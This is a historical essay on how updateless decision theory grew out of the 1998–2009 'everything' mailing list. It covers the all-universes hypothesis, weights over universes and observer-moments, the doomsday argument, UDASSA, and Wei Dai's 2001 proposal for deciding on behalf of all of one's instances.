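# How updateless decision theory grew out of the "everything" mailing list, 1998–2009

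## The all-universes hypothesis and the founding of the mailing list, 1997–1998

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, introduced it on the discussion site LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. An agent that follows UDT treats its choice as settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, whether in the agent itself, in an exact copy, or in a simulation that somebody else uses to predict it. The agent picks the output with the best overall results, weighting each possibility as it did before it observed anything. In January 1998, Dai had founded a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist. Its members argued about how to weigh universes and about what observers may infer from their own existence, and both problems also arise in UDT. The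 2009 post does not cite the list, so evidence for a connection has to come from dated messages and Dai's later remarks.

UDT departs from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice. In that theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by that outcome's probability, adds up the products and chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose a gardener must decide whether to cover her seedlings overnight. They are worth 100 to her, and the effort of covering them reduces that value by 10. There is a 20 per cent chance of frost, which would kill them if they were uncovered. Covering them is worth 90 whether or not there is frost. Leaving them uncovered has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80, so she should cover them.

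Now she hears a forecast of no frost, from a forecaster who is right on 90 per cent of frosty nights and 90 per cent of mild ones. She revises her probability of frost using a rule called Bayesian updating. A frosty night with a mistaken forecast had a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and a mild night with a correct one had 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance of frost is now 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7 per cent. Leaving the seedlings open is now worth 97.3, which is more than 90.

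She could also have decided before the forecast, by comparing policies. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation, which here is the forecast. "Cover if the forecast is frost, otherwise don't" has an expected value of 95.4 under her original probabilities, more than any other policy, and it leads to the same acts as updating. The two methods agree here because, as in ordinary situations, nothing that happens after one forecast depends on what she would have done after the other. If somebody could predict her response to the forecast she never heard, and paid or charged her for it, the two methods could disagree, and UDT would still use the original probabilities.

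### From the Extropians list to a list of its own

The 1998 list grew out of Extropians, an older mailing list for transhumanists (people who hope that technology will let humanity overcome its biological limits). Some of the later list's themes had already come up there. In *The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (1997) presented a probabilistic argument about human extinction that, he said, members had discussed half a year earlier without reaching a conclusion. In September and October 1997, Dai started threads on probability and copying and on a "many minds" interpretation of probability.

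The thread that led to the new list grew out of a remark by Hal Finney, a programmer who, like Dai, had been active on the Cypherpunks cryptography list. On 11 January 1998 Finney wrote that only a tiny range of physical constants seems to permit life of our kind, and that some people take this as a sign of a creator. In response, Dai (1998), in *algorithmic complexity of God*, asked what the shortest program is that outputs the parameters of this universe. If that program simply stores the numbers and prints them, the parameters are essentially random. If it instead runs the evolution of an intelligent being, who then works out which parameters would suit life, design is the simplest explanation.

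Finney (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, did not consider a single universe with random parameters a serious competitor, because life would be very unlikely to arise in it. He preferred to compare theories that make life certain, and proposed one in which universes are created with every variation on the parameters, which he thought was probably a simple theory. Bostrom (1998) objected in the same thread the next day that if all possible worlds exist in equal numbers, we should not expect to find ourselves in one as orderly as ours, since for every such world there are countless others in which pink elephants occasionally appear out of nowhere. In his second reply, Finney (1998) said he had meant only variations on our own physics, such as the number of dimensions and the strengths of the forces, which excluded worlds with such elephants. But he conceded that this choice might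 be just as limited as the single universe he had criticized.

Early on 15 January, Anders Sandberg (1998) posted a reference in the same thread to a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on computing all universes. In a further reply that afternoon, Dai (1998) compared it with a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and noted that neither man cited the other. He wrote that the idea was probably old and that Marvin Minsky had mentioned it in *Society of Mind* without knowing what to make of it, but that people had only recently realised it had consequences. He doubted that Extropians was the place to pursue them. He announced the new list that evening, less than thirteen hours after Sandberg's message.

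Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, suggested five questions for discussion:

- What is the set of all possible universes?
- What prior and posterior probabilities should I give to the universe I am in?
- Why do we believe that past and future are both non-random, but that the future is more random than the past?
- Before observing anything, should we expect the universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many?
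- How can we, or should we, predict the future and "postdict" the past?

All five concern what to believe rather than what to do, although according to the *Timeline*, Dai had opened a thread on "probability and decision theory" by 15 March. He named the papers by Schmidhuber and Tegmark, and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the doomsday argument, as a basis for discussion.

### Two versions of "everything"

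Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, takes "possible" to mean computable. Each universe moves in discrete time steps, and finitely many bits describe its state at any step. Its history is then the output of some program on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Schmidhuber imagines a Great Programmer who wants to run every program. Running them one after another would fail because many never stop, so the Great Programmer interleaves them, a method computer scientists call dovetailing. The first program in alphabetical order gets every second step of the machine, the next gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Every moment of every computable universe is eventually computed, and the creatures inside cannot tell how long the machine took between one moment and the next.

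The scheme is attractive because computing every universe takes less information than computing almost any single one. A program that lists and runs all programs is short, whereas a program for one arbitrarily chosen universe is nearly always long. Schmidhuber shows the latter by counting. His machine uses three symbols, so there are 3ⁿ possible histories of n symbols, but fewer than 3ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 symbols. Fewer than one history in 59,049 can therefore have such a program.

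In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark starts from mathematics instead of programs. His single postulate is that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. For mathematical existence he uses David Hilbert's criterion, freedom from contradiction. By physical existence he means that any "self-aware substructures" (observers) within the structure perceive themselves as living in a physically real world. His main argument is against the view that only some mathematical structures are physically real. Anyone who holds this view must explain why a structure in which the proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron is physically real and one with a ratio of 1,996 is not. If every structure is physically real, no such explanation is needed. Tegmark also makes the economy argument. Specifying a typical integer n takes about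 log₂ n bits, while a trivial program lists all the integers.

A contributor to Extropians later wrote, in *Existence vs non-existence*, that the two proposals amount to much the same thing, because one can more or less pair programs with mathematical objects. The match is inexact because Tegmark's ensemble is larger. It includes Schmidhuber's, since a run of a Turing machine is a mathematical structure, but it also includes continuous spacetimes and numbers that can be consistently defined but that no program could print digit by digit. Schmidhuber excludes these from the start, which leaves him with a list of programs, each with a definite length. That length can serve as a basis for weighting one universe against another, which Tegmark's proposal does not readily provide.

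The economy argument is also weaker than it first seems. The whole ensemble may be simple, but an inhabitant who wants to specify which universe she lives in still needs roughly as many bits as it would take to describe that universe by itself. Tegmark accepts something close to this when he says that all the complexity is in the observers' perceptions.

### Weights for universes

An inhabitant of such an ensemble lacks a measure, meaning a weight for each universe or for each observer within it. Without one, she cannot say that orderly universes are typical or that Bostrom's elephants are unlikely. Whether such a weight is an objective fact or something an agent chooses became one of the central disputes in this history.

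Tegmark's formula for prediction contains the plainest possible choice. He labels structures i, observers j and moments t, and asks how probable it is that an observer who has perceived Y will perceive X after a further interval Δt. In the case where observers do not branch, the answer is

P(X | Y) ∝ Σ P(X | i, j, t+Δt) × P(Y | i, j, t),

with the sum running over all i, j and t. Each probability on the right is 1 if the observer in that position has the perception and 0 if not, so the formula is a head count in which every consistent case counts once. He can draw a test from this. If spaces of every dimension could hold observers, a three-dimensional one would have measure zero among them, and our finding ourselves in one would refute the theory. Tegmark once thought that it had. What rescued the theory, in his view, was the discovery that stable atoms cannot exist in more than three dimensions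 of space.

Head counts fail, however, when there are infinitely many separate cases, because no probability distribution can give them all equal weight. Probabilities must add up to 1. If each of infinitely many universes has weight zero, the total is zero, and if each has a weight of one in a billion, the first two billion already add up to 2. Dai (1999) made the same point about observers in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, part of an exchange with Bostrom. He allowed that a universe may contain infinitely many observers, but said that a person could not then be equally likely to be any one of them. Tegmark had already acknowledged that his theory needs "some form of measure" and that his sums were only a formal notation.

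Some universes must weigh more than others, then, and the universal distribution is a principled way to decide which. It goes back to the work of Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin on computation and probability. It gives an output x the weight

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p that produce x. Equivalently, toss a coin for each bit of a program and feed the result to the machine: m(x) is the chance that the machine prints x and halts. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no complete program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total at or below 1. (Schmidhuber's version has 1/3 in place of 1/2, because of his three symbols.)

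Suppose that universe A has a single program of 10 bits and universe B a single program of 20 bits. A weighs 1/1,024 and B weighs 1/1,048,576, so A outweighs B by a factor of 1,024. If these were the only candidates, an inhabitant who could not tell them apart should be 99.9 per cent confident of living in A. If B also has a second program, of 12 bits, the factor drops to about 4, and nearly all of B's weight comes from the new program. In general, the shortest programs for an output account for its weight, up to a constant factor.

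This gives Bostrom an answer. A program that runs a lawful universe with an exception somewhere needs the lawful program plus an instruction for making exceptions, say 10 extra bits, and a description of the exception. There are infinitely many possible exceptions, but their descriptions are self-delimiting too, so the weights of the descriptions add up to at most 1. All the irregular variants together therefore weigh at most 1/1,024 as much as the lawful original. Schmidhuber draws a similar conclusion about our own world, arguing that since its history so far is regular, a short program probably runs it, and we may hope that it will stay regular.

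One weakness is that the length of a program, and therefore its weight, depends on the machine. Schmidhuber calls the choice of machine unimportant, because a fixed compiler translates programs for one machine into programs for another and so changes the weights by at most a constant factor. This factor does not grow with the length of the history, but it can be huge. A 100-bit compiler allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. That hardly matters for predictions from a long run of data, but it may decide a comparison of two particular universes.

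### The doomsday argument and its assumptions

Assigning weights to universes doesn't determine how to reason about one's position inside a universe. Anthropic reasoning is the attempt to draw conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists as an observer of a certain kind. Its best-known example is the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed at length.

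Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, explains the argument with two urns. One contains ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you do not know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so by Bayes' theorem even odds become 99.999 per cent for the small urn. In the doomsday argument, people in order of birth take the place of the balls, and your own rank is about sixty billion. If you began with even odds between a total of 100 billion humans and a total of ten trillion, the same calculation makes you 99 per cent sure of the smaller total, and therefore that humanity will end early.

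The step from balls to people needs an assumption, which Bostrom later named the self-sampling assumption (SSA). It says that you should reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class, which is the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his later book *Anthropic Bias*, he derives the argument from SSA, a few empirical premises, and a reference class that includes all observers.

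The reference class cannot include oak trees, since you could not have turned out to be an oak. Nor can you define it in terms of yourself, as "everyone born on my birthday or later", and then be surprised at how early you come in it. Bostrom lists five candidates within these limits, from people who think about the doomsday argument to everyone who is conscious, and finds no convincing ground for choosing among them. The choice matters because, with the narrowest class, the "doom" might be only that people lose interest in the argument. Bostrom also proposes counting episodes of life instead of whole individuals, to deal with people who live longer or think about the question more. This was a step towards the observer-moment, one observer's state of experience and memory at one instant, which became the list's preferred unit.

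One can block the conclusion by adding the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Bostrom at this time called an axiom. Under SIA, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads and one on tails, and you are one of the people created. SSA alone leaves you at even odds, but adding SIA makes you favour heads by ten to one, because heads gives you ten times as many chances to exist. In the doomsday case, SIA multiplies the odds of the larger population by 100 and your birth rank divides them by 100, so the odds end up unchanged. Bostrom credits this cancellation to Dennis Dieks, with a proof by Kopf and colleagues.

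Bostrom still did not endorse SIA. He was troubled by an objection from Leslie that if you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers, SIA raises that probability to 1. One possible way out he mentions is to believe, as the philosopher David Lewis did, that all possible worlds exist, in which case one should have expected infinitely many observers all along.

The all-universes hypothesis also affects the doomsday argument directly. Bostrom (1997) had stressed on the Extropians mailing list that the argument fails if a short-lived race and a long-lived one both exist. Each race has exactly one member with birth rank sixty billion, so learning that this is your rank leaves you equally likely to belong to either. If every possible universe exists, then both races exist, and learning your rank no longer shifts the odds toward the short-lived one. The odds instead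 depend entirely on the measure, which gives each race's universe its weight.

Bostrom also rejected an argument that seems to favour SIA. If everyone in the coin-toss case guesses heads, either ten people are right or one is wrong. He replied that how many others are right has no bearing on what I should believe. That is a good reply about belief, but the number plainly matters when ten people make the same choice and it has consequences for all of them. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, later suggested that taking all these consequences into account when deciding might make the reference class unnecessary.

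### The people on the list

Dai, Finney and Bostrom had been arguing with one another before the list existed, and Bostrom thanks the other two in his doomsday paper. He was still discussing his work on the list in October 2000, by then his doctoral thesis on observational selection effects. Schmidhuber also took part. Two other prominent contributors were Russell Standish, an Australian computational scientist, and Bruno Marchal, a logician in Brussels who held that if the mind is a computation, physics must follow from arithmetic. In November 1998 a member looked through the archive and found that Tegmark had never posted.

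That member was Jacques Mallah, a graduate student who signed himself "Many Worlder / Devil's Advocate". He had proposed running all programs at the same speed and measuring each by the number of conscious computations it carries out as time goes to infinity. Dai objected that the result would depend on the computer. A quantum computer would run quantum universes much faster than a Turing machine could, and so give their inhabitants more measure. Mallah (1998), in *Re: hypotheses of everything; measure*, accepted the example but concluded that even if all possibilities exist, there are still free parameters in how one counts them. He doubted that anyone could reach the more ambitious goal of a theory that contains no information at all.

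Under Mallah's counting rule, if there are 900 people called Bob and 100 called Tom, a typical observation has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to a Bob, even if all the Bobs are identical. Lifespan also counts. If the Bobs live only 1/36 as long as the Toms, their share falls to 20 per cent (Mallah wrote 25, which is their measure as a fraction of the Toms'). Because each separate running of a mind adds weight, the rule requires a theory of when a physical process runs a given computation and how many times, which Mallah had. Dai had already sketched another approach on 9 June 1998, in *possibilities for I and Q*. He proposed describing each observer-instant as a string of bits and applying the universal distribution to the strings, instead of counting. This was a short step from the proposal later called UDASSA.

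## A probability for every observer-moment, 1998–1999

Dai's June 1998 sketch was part of the list's first large project, deriving predictions from a probability measure over observer-moments. Within six weeks of the list's founding, members had found they could not agree on what a probability is for a person who may have many copies.

### Puzzles about copies, spring 1998

On 21 February 1998 Dai posted a puzzle under the title "another paradox and a solution". It concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. An experimenter and an assistant arrange for some of the experimenter's instances to die, and both seem to gain money by it.

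In an example of the trade with invented figures, the experimenter has $100 and tosses a quantum coin. In the heads branch, a device kills him and the assistant takes the $100. In the tails branch, the assistant pays him $50. Every surviving experimenter has $150. The assistant gains $100 in one branch and loses $50 in the other, an average gain of $25. The trade seems good for the experimenter under Tegmark's formula for prediction, because the formula divides all the probability among things that an observer will perceive, and the dead perceive nothing.

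Bostrom replied that the money comes, in a sense, from the dead instances of the experimenter, whose property the assistant and the survivors divide. Nothing moves between branches. The scheme only removes the experimenter from the branches where he is poor, which Bostrom compared to killing the poor to raise the average standard of living. Dai liked the description but still thought something was wrong with a theory that makes it rational to play Russian roulette, if only because its believers would quickly become fewer.

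Bostrom answered that what is rational depends on one's goals. A man who cares only about the average prosperity of his future continuations might be right to kill off the poorest 99 per cent of them. Most people also care how many continuations there are, so roulette does not appeal to them. In the invented case, an experimenter who adds up his wealth over both branches starts with $200 and ends with $150, so he should refuse. This answer changes only the values in the calculation and keeps the probabilities the same.

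Dai also worried about what it could mean, if everything exists, to give a probability to "there will be n experiences of type A". Bostrom agreed that such a statement would be either certain or false. An observer could still ask what fraction of his own future continuations will perceive A, and treat that fraction as his subjective probability. On the all-universes hypothesis, then, ordinary uncertainty about the world becomes uncertainty about one's own place in it, and a measure over observer-moments has to replace the probabilities of events.

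In March, in "probability and decision theory", Dai asked on what basis anyone chooses a theory of probability. He suspected that probability means nothing outside decision theory, in which case the real problem is how to choose a decision theory. One could test a decision theory by its predictions about real agents, but the test would use probabilities, and it would be circular if those came from the theory being tested. In a postscript he suggested there might be two theories, a normative one about how one should act and a positive one about how others do act, with the first supplying the probabilities for judging the second. He still saw no basis for choosing the normative theory.

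Finney suggested that evolution could help answer the question. He argued that our instinctive grasp of probability developed over a long period because it was useful, and that one could build a toy universe of evolving replicators to see which probability theories succeed there. He didn't think it was circular to use probability to study this, since it had worked in many areas. But he allowed that the list might be stretching it into areas where it works less well, and gave Dai's copying paradoxes as his example. That concession weakens his reply a good deal, because our ancestors never had to bet on the outcome of their own duplication, so natural selection could not have favoured one rule for such bets over another. A toy universe could include copying, but its designer would first have to decide whether success means more copies or richer ones, which was the point at issue in February.

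The rules also diverge in a case Bostrom described in a thread called "predictions". An experimenter tosses a coin and looks at it, then tosses a second coin without looking. If both land heads, the experimenter is duplicated. Each person then sees a card of a different colour and says how likely it is that the second coin landed heads. If all outcomes occur, there are five people: one each for tails–tails, tails–heads and heads–tails, and two for heads–heads. Three of them remember heads on the first toss, and two of those three will find heads on the second, so each of the three should say 2/3. The cards let each person ask about someone definite, such as "the one who saw yellow". With unlimited computing power, he could deduce how that person's second coin landed and would answer 1 or 0, so the 2/3 reflects only what he cannot compute.

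Just before the duplication, the same man would have said 1/2, and he has since learnt only the colour of a card. Christopher Maloney revived Dai's original question the following year, judging that the thread had never resolved it. He offered an alternative calculation in which the probability stays at 1/2, because somebody who sees heads will certainly go on remembering heads.

In the same thread, Dai raised a separate problem about choice. Normally the effects of a choice are the events that would not have occurred without it. But if every universe exists, there is already a fact about how each decision turns out in each universe, and there is no "meta-universe" in which you choose differently or choose the same thing less often. Bostrom asked why there could not be one. An agent could not use any measure over observer-moments to work out what its choices change.

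### Observer-moments and their weights

In the scheme of 9 June 1998, Dai put choice aside and also left out what he called the theory of identity, which would say which later observer-moments continue the present one. Predictions of the form "I will observe X" need such a theory, but he considered them untestable, since all that anybody has to go on is present experience and memory. What remained was the probability of "I currently observe X". For this he needed a set I of all observer-moments and a probability measure Q over the set. He listed four candidates:

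- Take the finite strings of bits that represent observer-moments, and weight each string by the universal distribution.
- Take the infinite inputs that make a universal machine print such a string. All the inputs that begin with the same l bits together receive a weight proportional to 2⁻ˡ.
- Take the observer-moments in every world that a string can encode, and give each of them the full universal weight of its world.
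- Take the same observer-moments, but divide the weight of each world equally among those in it.

Weighting the strings and weighting the inputs give the same probabilities for present observations. *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, a message to the list, illustrates why short descriptions get more weight when the inputs are infinite. The first n bits carry the information and the rest can be anything, so a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all infinite strings match. Dai thought working with inputs might make it easier to add a theory of identity later.

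Of the two rules that start from worlds, one gives every observer-moment the full weight of its world, which favours populous worlds. The other divides that weight among the world's observer-moments, which removes the advantage. The difference is much like that between reasoning with and without the self-indication assumption (SIA).

Dai discarded the full-weight rule immediately, because worlds that only count would dominate it. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is very short, and if it counts far enough, its output includes the description of every observer-moment many times over. Making it count a thousand times further adds only a few bits to the program but vastly more observer-moments. Sharing the weight avoids this problem, but works only for worlds with finitely many observer-moments. It is also sensitive to what counts as an observer, since each one added to a world reduces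 the others' share. The rules that weight strings or inputs are less affected by this, though Dai allowed that the sharing rule might be easier to interpret intuitively.

### Counting conscious computations

Mallah wanted to count conscious computations instead. Dai objected in November 1998 that the count depends on the computer. Mallah replied that his rule was an interesting choice because it was simple.

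His rule also depends on when two computers count as two minds. Finney had imagined identical computers joined by connections of variable resistance. Mallah held that an implementation must have the right causal relationships between states, including states that the computation could have passed through but did not. If the connections are so tight that nobody could start some of the machines in a different state from the others, the machines form one implementation. If the resistance is high enough for each to behave independently, they form several. The AI would report the same feeling in both cases, so only the number of implementations differs.

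Mallah used the count to argue against "quantum suicide", the practice of tying one's death to a quantum event and expecting always to find oneself in a branch where one survived. He argued that survivors do exist but their measure has shrunk, and that surviving an attempt is neither evidence for many worlds nor a reason to expect to survive the next one. If people called Bob have a half-life of 20 years, three quarters of all Bob-observations belong to Bobs under 40, and a negligible share belongs to Bobs over 1,000. On this account, the February experimenter's mistake is to consider only proportions among the living and ignore the fall in his total measure.

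In January 1999 the argument turned to what to count. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, began with two computers that independently run the same AI program on the same inputs, and so should contribute twice as much to the measure of conscious experience as one computer does. Dai then supposed that the second computer doesn't run the program but copies the state of the first after every operation. If consciousness depends on computation, the copying adds nothing, because the program runs only once. If it depends on information, the contribution still doubles, because there are two copies of the AI's state at any time.

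One reply was that it matters only whether a program runs at all, and that the speed, number and medium of the runs make no difference. Dai answered that if everything exists, every conscious experience would then have the same measure, so there could be only finitely many experiences. Finney pointed out that measure can vary without any copying. Two quantum branches may have unequal measures although there is only one of each, because measure is an inherent property of a branch. He was less sure that the idea would carry over from quantum mechanics to a model in which everything exists.

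Dai leaned towards information, arguing that nobody had formally defined what it means to "instantiate" a computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, replied that nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information either. On 21 January, Dai proposed a measure that requires neither definition.

### The proposal later called UDASSA

The *Timeline of decision theory*, which the researcher Issa Rice started, dates the first description of UDASSA to that message. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The calculation has three steps.

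To assign a probability to an observer-moment, one first writes it as a string of bits in some fixed format. The string's weight under the universal distribution then serves as the relative probability of being that observer-moment. Every program that prints the string contributes to this weight.

For observers like us, most of the weight probably comes from programs with two parts, according to Finney's later write-up, *Summary of UDASSA*. One part generates a universe in which the observer evolves, and the other picks the observer out of it and prints the string. If the parts have lengths u and s, such a program contributes

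2⁻ᵘ × 2⁻ˢ = 2⁻⁽ᵘ⁺ˢ⁾.

Suppose, for example, that it takes 300 bits to specify a universe and another 100 to locate an observer in it. A 400-bit program can then print the string that describes the observer-moment, and it contributes 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ to the observer-moment's weight. If the universe contains a second, identical copy that is just as easy to locate, a second 400-bit program prints the same string, and the weight doubles to 2⁻³⁹⁹. If the string is a billion bits long and has no shorter description that leaves out the universe, a program that stores and prints it contributes only about 2 to the minus one billion. A person in this position should therefore be almost certain that she is part of the universe and not an isolated pattern.

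Nine days after Dai's message, Finney applied the same arithmetic to the counting program. He explained that such a program is short and does print the pattern of every mind somewhere, but amid so much garbage that saying where to look takes about as much information as the pattern itself. He made a similar argument about a vat of water. Among the billions of molecular collisions in it, one could select a few that match the firing of his neurons while he is thinking. But a program that made the selection would practically have to include a full neural simulation, so the water would contribute vanishingly little. This approach replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is conscious with the question of how much the system contributes to a given mind.

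In Dai's question about the two computers, the second machine holds another copy of the AI's state, which a program can read from there. If the copy is as easy to find as the original, it counts in full, although it computes nothing. Under Mallah's rule the copy would not count, because the second machine does not run the AI's program independently.

The method also works for universes with infinitely many observers. The parts of programs that locate observers are self-delimiting, so for a given universe program their weights add up to at most 1. The total weight that observers get from that program therefore cannot exceed its own 2⁻³⁰⁰, however many observers the universe contains. *UDASSA*, a page of notes on Rice's wiki, lists this as an advantage over first choosing a universe and then weighting all its observer-moments equally, which fails when there are infinitely many.

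The result depends largely on what "equally easy to locate" means. In Bostrom's coin toss, there are ten people if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails. If a program of the same length can find each of the eleven, the odds favour heads by ten to one, as under SIA. If picking one person out of ten takes an extra 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10), each of the ten has only a tenth of the weight, and the odds are even. The same ambiguity arises in the notes on Rice's wiki, with another puzzle. UDASSA replaces a dispute about principles with facts about the lengths of programs, but nobody knows those facts, and the universal distribution can only be approximated, not computed.

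Finney had his own doubts from the start. It seemed odd to him to give a mind less weight because noise surrounds it, when a string cannot "know" what surrounds it. But he also saw no more reason to favour short programs than short outputs. Penalising programs for a long running time seemed just as plausible, so no single way of measuring contributions stood out.

He nevertheless came to see the proposal as the best way out of a dilemma, which Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, set out as three claims that seem true but cannot all be:

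- It is a matter of interpretation whether a system is running a given program.
- Running the right program creates any conscious entity you like.
- It is an objective matter whether a given conscious entity exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong ten years later, had looked for an objective definition of running a program, found none, and come to doubt that running a program is enough for consciousness. The roboticist Hans Moravec's view amounted to giving up objective existence, so that from some points of view a sofa contains Einstein's mind as much as his brain did. Finney leaned towards the view that interpretation is not arbitrary, because a simple mapping connects Einstein's brain to his thoughts, while a sofa would need an extremely complicated one. This gives degrees of fit instead of the desired yes or no, and Dai's version turns those degrees into probabilities. The degrees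 depend on the choice of machine, but Finney thought that in Dai's version this would give wrong answers only in a vanishingly small set of worlds.

In June 1999, Finney called the approach "fascinating and promising" but named two obstacles to its acceptance. The approach makes a theory of consciousness depend on many universes, and it drops the standard premise that it does not matter what a computer is made of or how it works. One strange consequence of dropping that premise is that a larger brain's observer-moments have more measure than a smaller brain's, even if their thoughts are the same, because the larger brain is easier to find in a universe.

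Finney's write-up assumes that only information objects exist, including integers, universes and programs as well as observers, and that the universal distribution gives each its measure. In *UD + ASSA*, an earlier version he sent to the list, Finney (2005) admitted that this account of what exists was stronger than his account of how we relate to it. He described that relation in a sentence he called vague, which said that you are more likely to be an information object of high measure. Taken literally, this suggests that you might be a table or the number 3, so he considered only objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. That restriction brings back a reference class with a loose boundary. Five days later, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) added that the distribution gives probability zero to a device that can decide whether any program will halt. He wrote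 that we should hesitate to make the distribution the foundation of everything unless we are certain that no such device can exist.

Dai argued against UDASSA in 2007. When Paul Christiano independently arrived at the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), Dai commented that UDASSA had been his main approach to anthropic reasoning until he gave it up in favour of UDT. His comment is direct evidence that UDT replaced UDASSA in his thinking about anthropics, but it does not show that he built UDT out of parts of UDASSA.

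### Explanation and prediction

A week after proposing the measure, Dai denied that it could predict anything. He told Finney that the premise that you are a random selection from all beings should be used to explain things, not to draw conclusions. He compared it to a hand of cards. Once you know your cards, the distribution they came from will not help you play, but it helps explain why you hold them. Similarly, if Hal Finney has a larger measure than a bug-eyed alien, that helps explain why you are Finney.

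Finney objected that a good explanation should yield new predictions, and that card players get many hands whereas we seem to live only once. He also considered himself an unlikely draw, since he had a good education and lived in a wealthy country while most people were poor. He found random observer-moments even harder to accept, and asked whether his consciousness was supposed to spend an instant in 1999, then jump to a slave in ancient Rome and then to an alien. He added that a high-resolution X-ray of his brain would copy its state and so raise the measure of that instant, and asked whether he should expect to notice himself spending more time there.

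Dai conceded that he too was atypical, though far less so than a mind that forms for a moment out of bouncing air molecules. He said that nobody can directly experience his own measure, just as nobody could tell if someone gradually replaced his neurons with simulators. As for the jumping, he said that consciousness does not move and that its apparent flow is an illusion. A person who gives up the illusion should expect to experience exactly what he is experiencing now. A person who keeps it has to work out whether his thread of experience can end. If it can, he should expect eventually to experience nothing, and if it always continues or merges with others, he should expect immortality. Intellectually, Dai preferred to give up the illusion, because that was simplest.

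This view is simple, but it makes the measure of little use to anyone making a decision. A choice concerns what happens next, and on this view the theory gives only the probability that you would be in your present observer-moment. In his later write-up, Finney keeps the link to the future and says that a person who faces a high-measure and a low-measure future should expect the high-measure one. That claim requires some account of which future moments belong to that person, a question Dai had set aside in June 1998.

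### Digits of pi and infinite universes

In March and April 1999, Dai and Bostrom took up SIA again in the thread "reasoning under computational limitations". Dai had asked whether it always makes sense to assign probabilities to the answer of a computation one cannot carry out. Bostrom replied that one can find a person's subjective probability by asking at what odds he would bet.

Dai then turned this into a test of SIA. A machine computes the 100!-th digit of pi (100! is a number 158 digits long) and creates one person if the digit is odd and ten people if it is even. You are one of the people created, and you are asked whether the digit is more likely to be even. Under SIA, even is ten times as likely as odd, a probability of about 91 per cent. The case resembles Bostrom's coin toss but avoids the problem of defining a "fair" coin. If all universes exist, the coin lands heads in some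 and tails in others, so both the group of ten and the single person are real, whereas the digit is the same in every universe. An agent with logical omniscience, one that knew every consequence of what it knows, would already know the digit, so there would be no uncertainty for SIA to act on.

Dai had his own version of the assumption, SIA-1, and spoke of the "total measure of observer-instants", which one could think of as the fraction of a universe's whole history that consists of observers. Bostrom asked how to define a fraction when both the observers and the universe may be infinite. Density would not work, because it can differ from region to region, and it seemed strange that the observers' location or grouping should matter.

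Dai agreed that infinity is a problem, since averages over an infinite universe may not converge. As an invented example, suppose observers stand in a line, with 1 in red, then 10 in blue, 100 in red, 1,000 in blue and so on. As you count along, the share in red swings between about 9 and 91 per cent forever. The only solution Dai saw was to assume that you are more likely in advance to be near some preferred position. If the first observer in the line has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the chance of being in red has a definite value, just over 50 per cent.

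The remaining problem was where to put the preferred position. Dai suggested the Big Bang as a natural choice. Bostrom replied that any choice seems equally arbitrary to somebody who does not know where he is, and that infinitely many points would qualify as nearest to the beginning. Dai accepted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary but said that physical constants are too, and that a complete theory of an infinite universe has to include both.

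In UDASSA, a choice of this kind follows automatically, because a place near an easily described landmark takes fewer bits to specify. The notes on Rice's wiki describe an uncomfortable consequence. If one person takes k fewer bits to locate than another, she has 2ᵏ times the measure, though both feel equally real. Her measure also changes as she walks around a park.

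## Deciding for all one's instances, and measure as a matter of concern, 2001

By the end of 1999, members of the list had proposed several ways to calculate how likely one is to be a given observer-moment, but they had not agreed on how to use the result to make decisions. In 2001 Dai started from decisions instead. In February he described a way for an agent to choose without having to work out which observer it is. In December he proposed that the measure over universes is part of the agent's values. Both messages come close to the 2009 theory, but neither contains all of it.

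### An oracle that searches for itself

Dai wrote on 15 February that selecting the right reference class is a serious problem for anthropic reasoning, but that people might not need anthropic reasoning to take advantage of a theory of everything. He illustrated this with a non-sentient oracle, a machine that answers people's questions in order to further some goal, such as social welfare on a given definition. Most proposals for the reference class leave out things that are not conscious, so the oracle cannot reason as if it were a random member of one. It can still decide what to answer, in three steps:

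1. It simulates all possible worlds and searches them for instances of itself that have significant measure and are about to answer the question it is considering.
2. For each possible answer, it computes the approximate consequences for the "meta-universe", meaning all the worlds together, if every one of those instances gave that answer.
3. It gives the answer whose consequences its value function ranks highest.

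A conscious being can follow the same procedure. Dai's example is a bet on a coin that has already been tossed. The usual approach starts by finding the probability that it landed heads, which Dai thought would involve anthropic reasoning. A person who follows the procedure skips this step. She knows that the coin landed heads in some worlds and tails in others, and that both kinds of world contain instances of her who can't tell which kind they are in. She compares what would happen if every instance accepted the bet with what would happen if they all refused.

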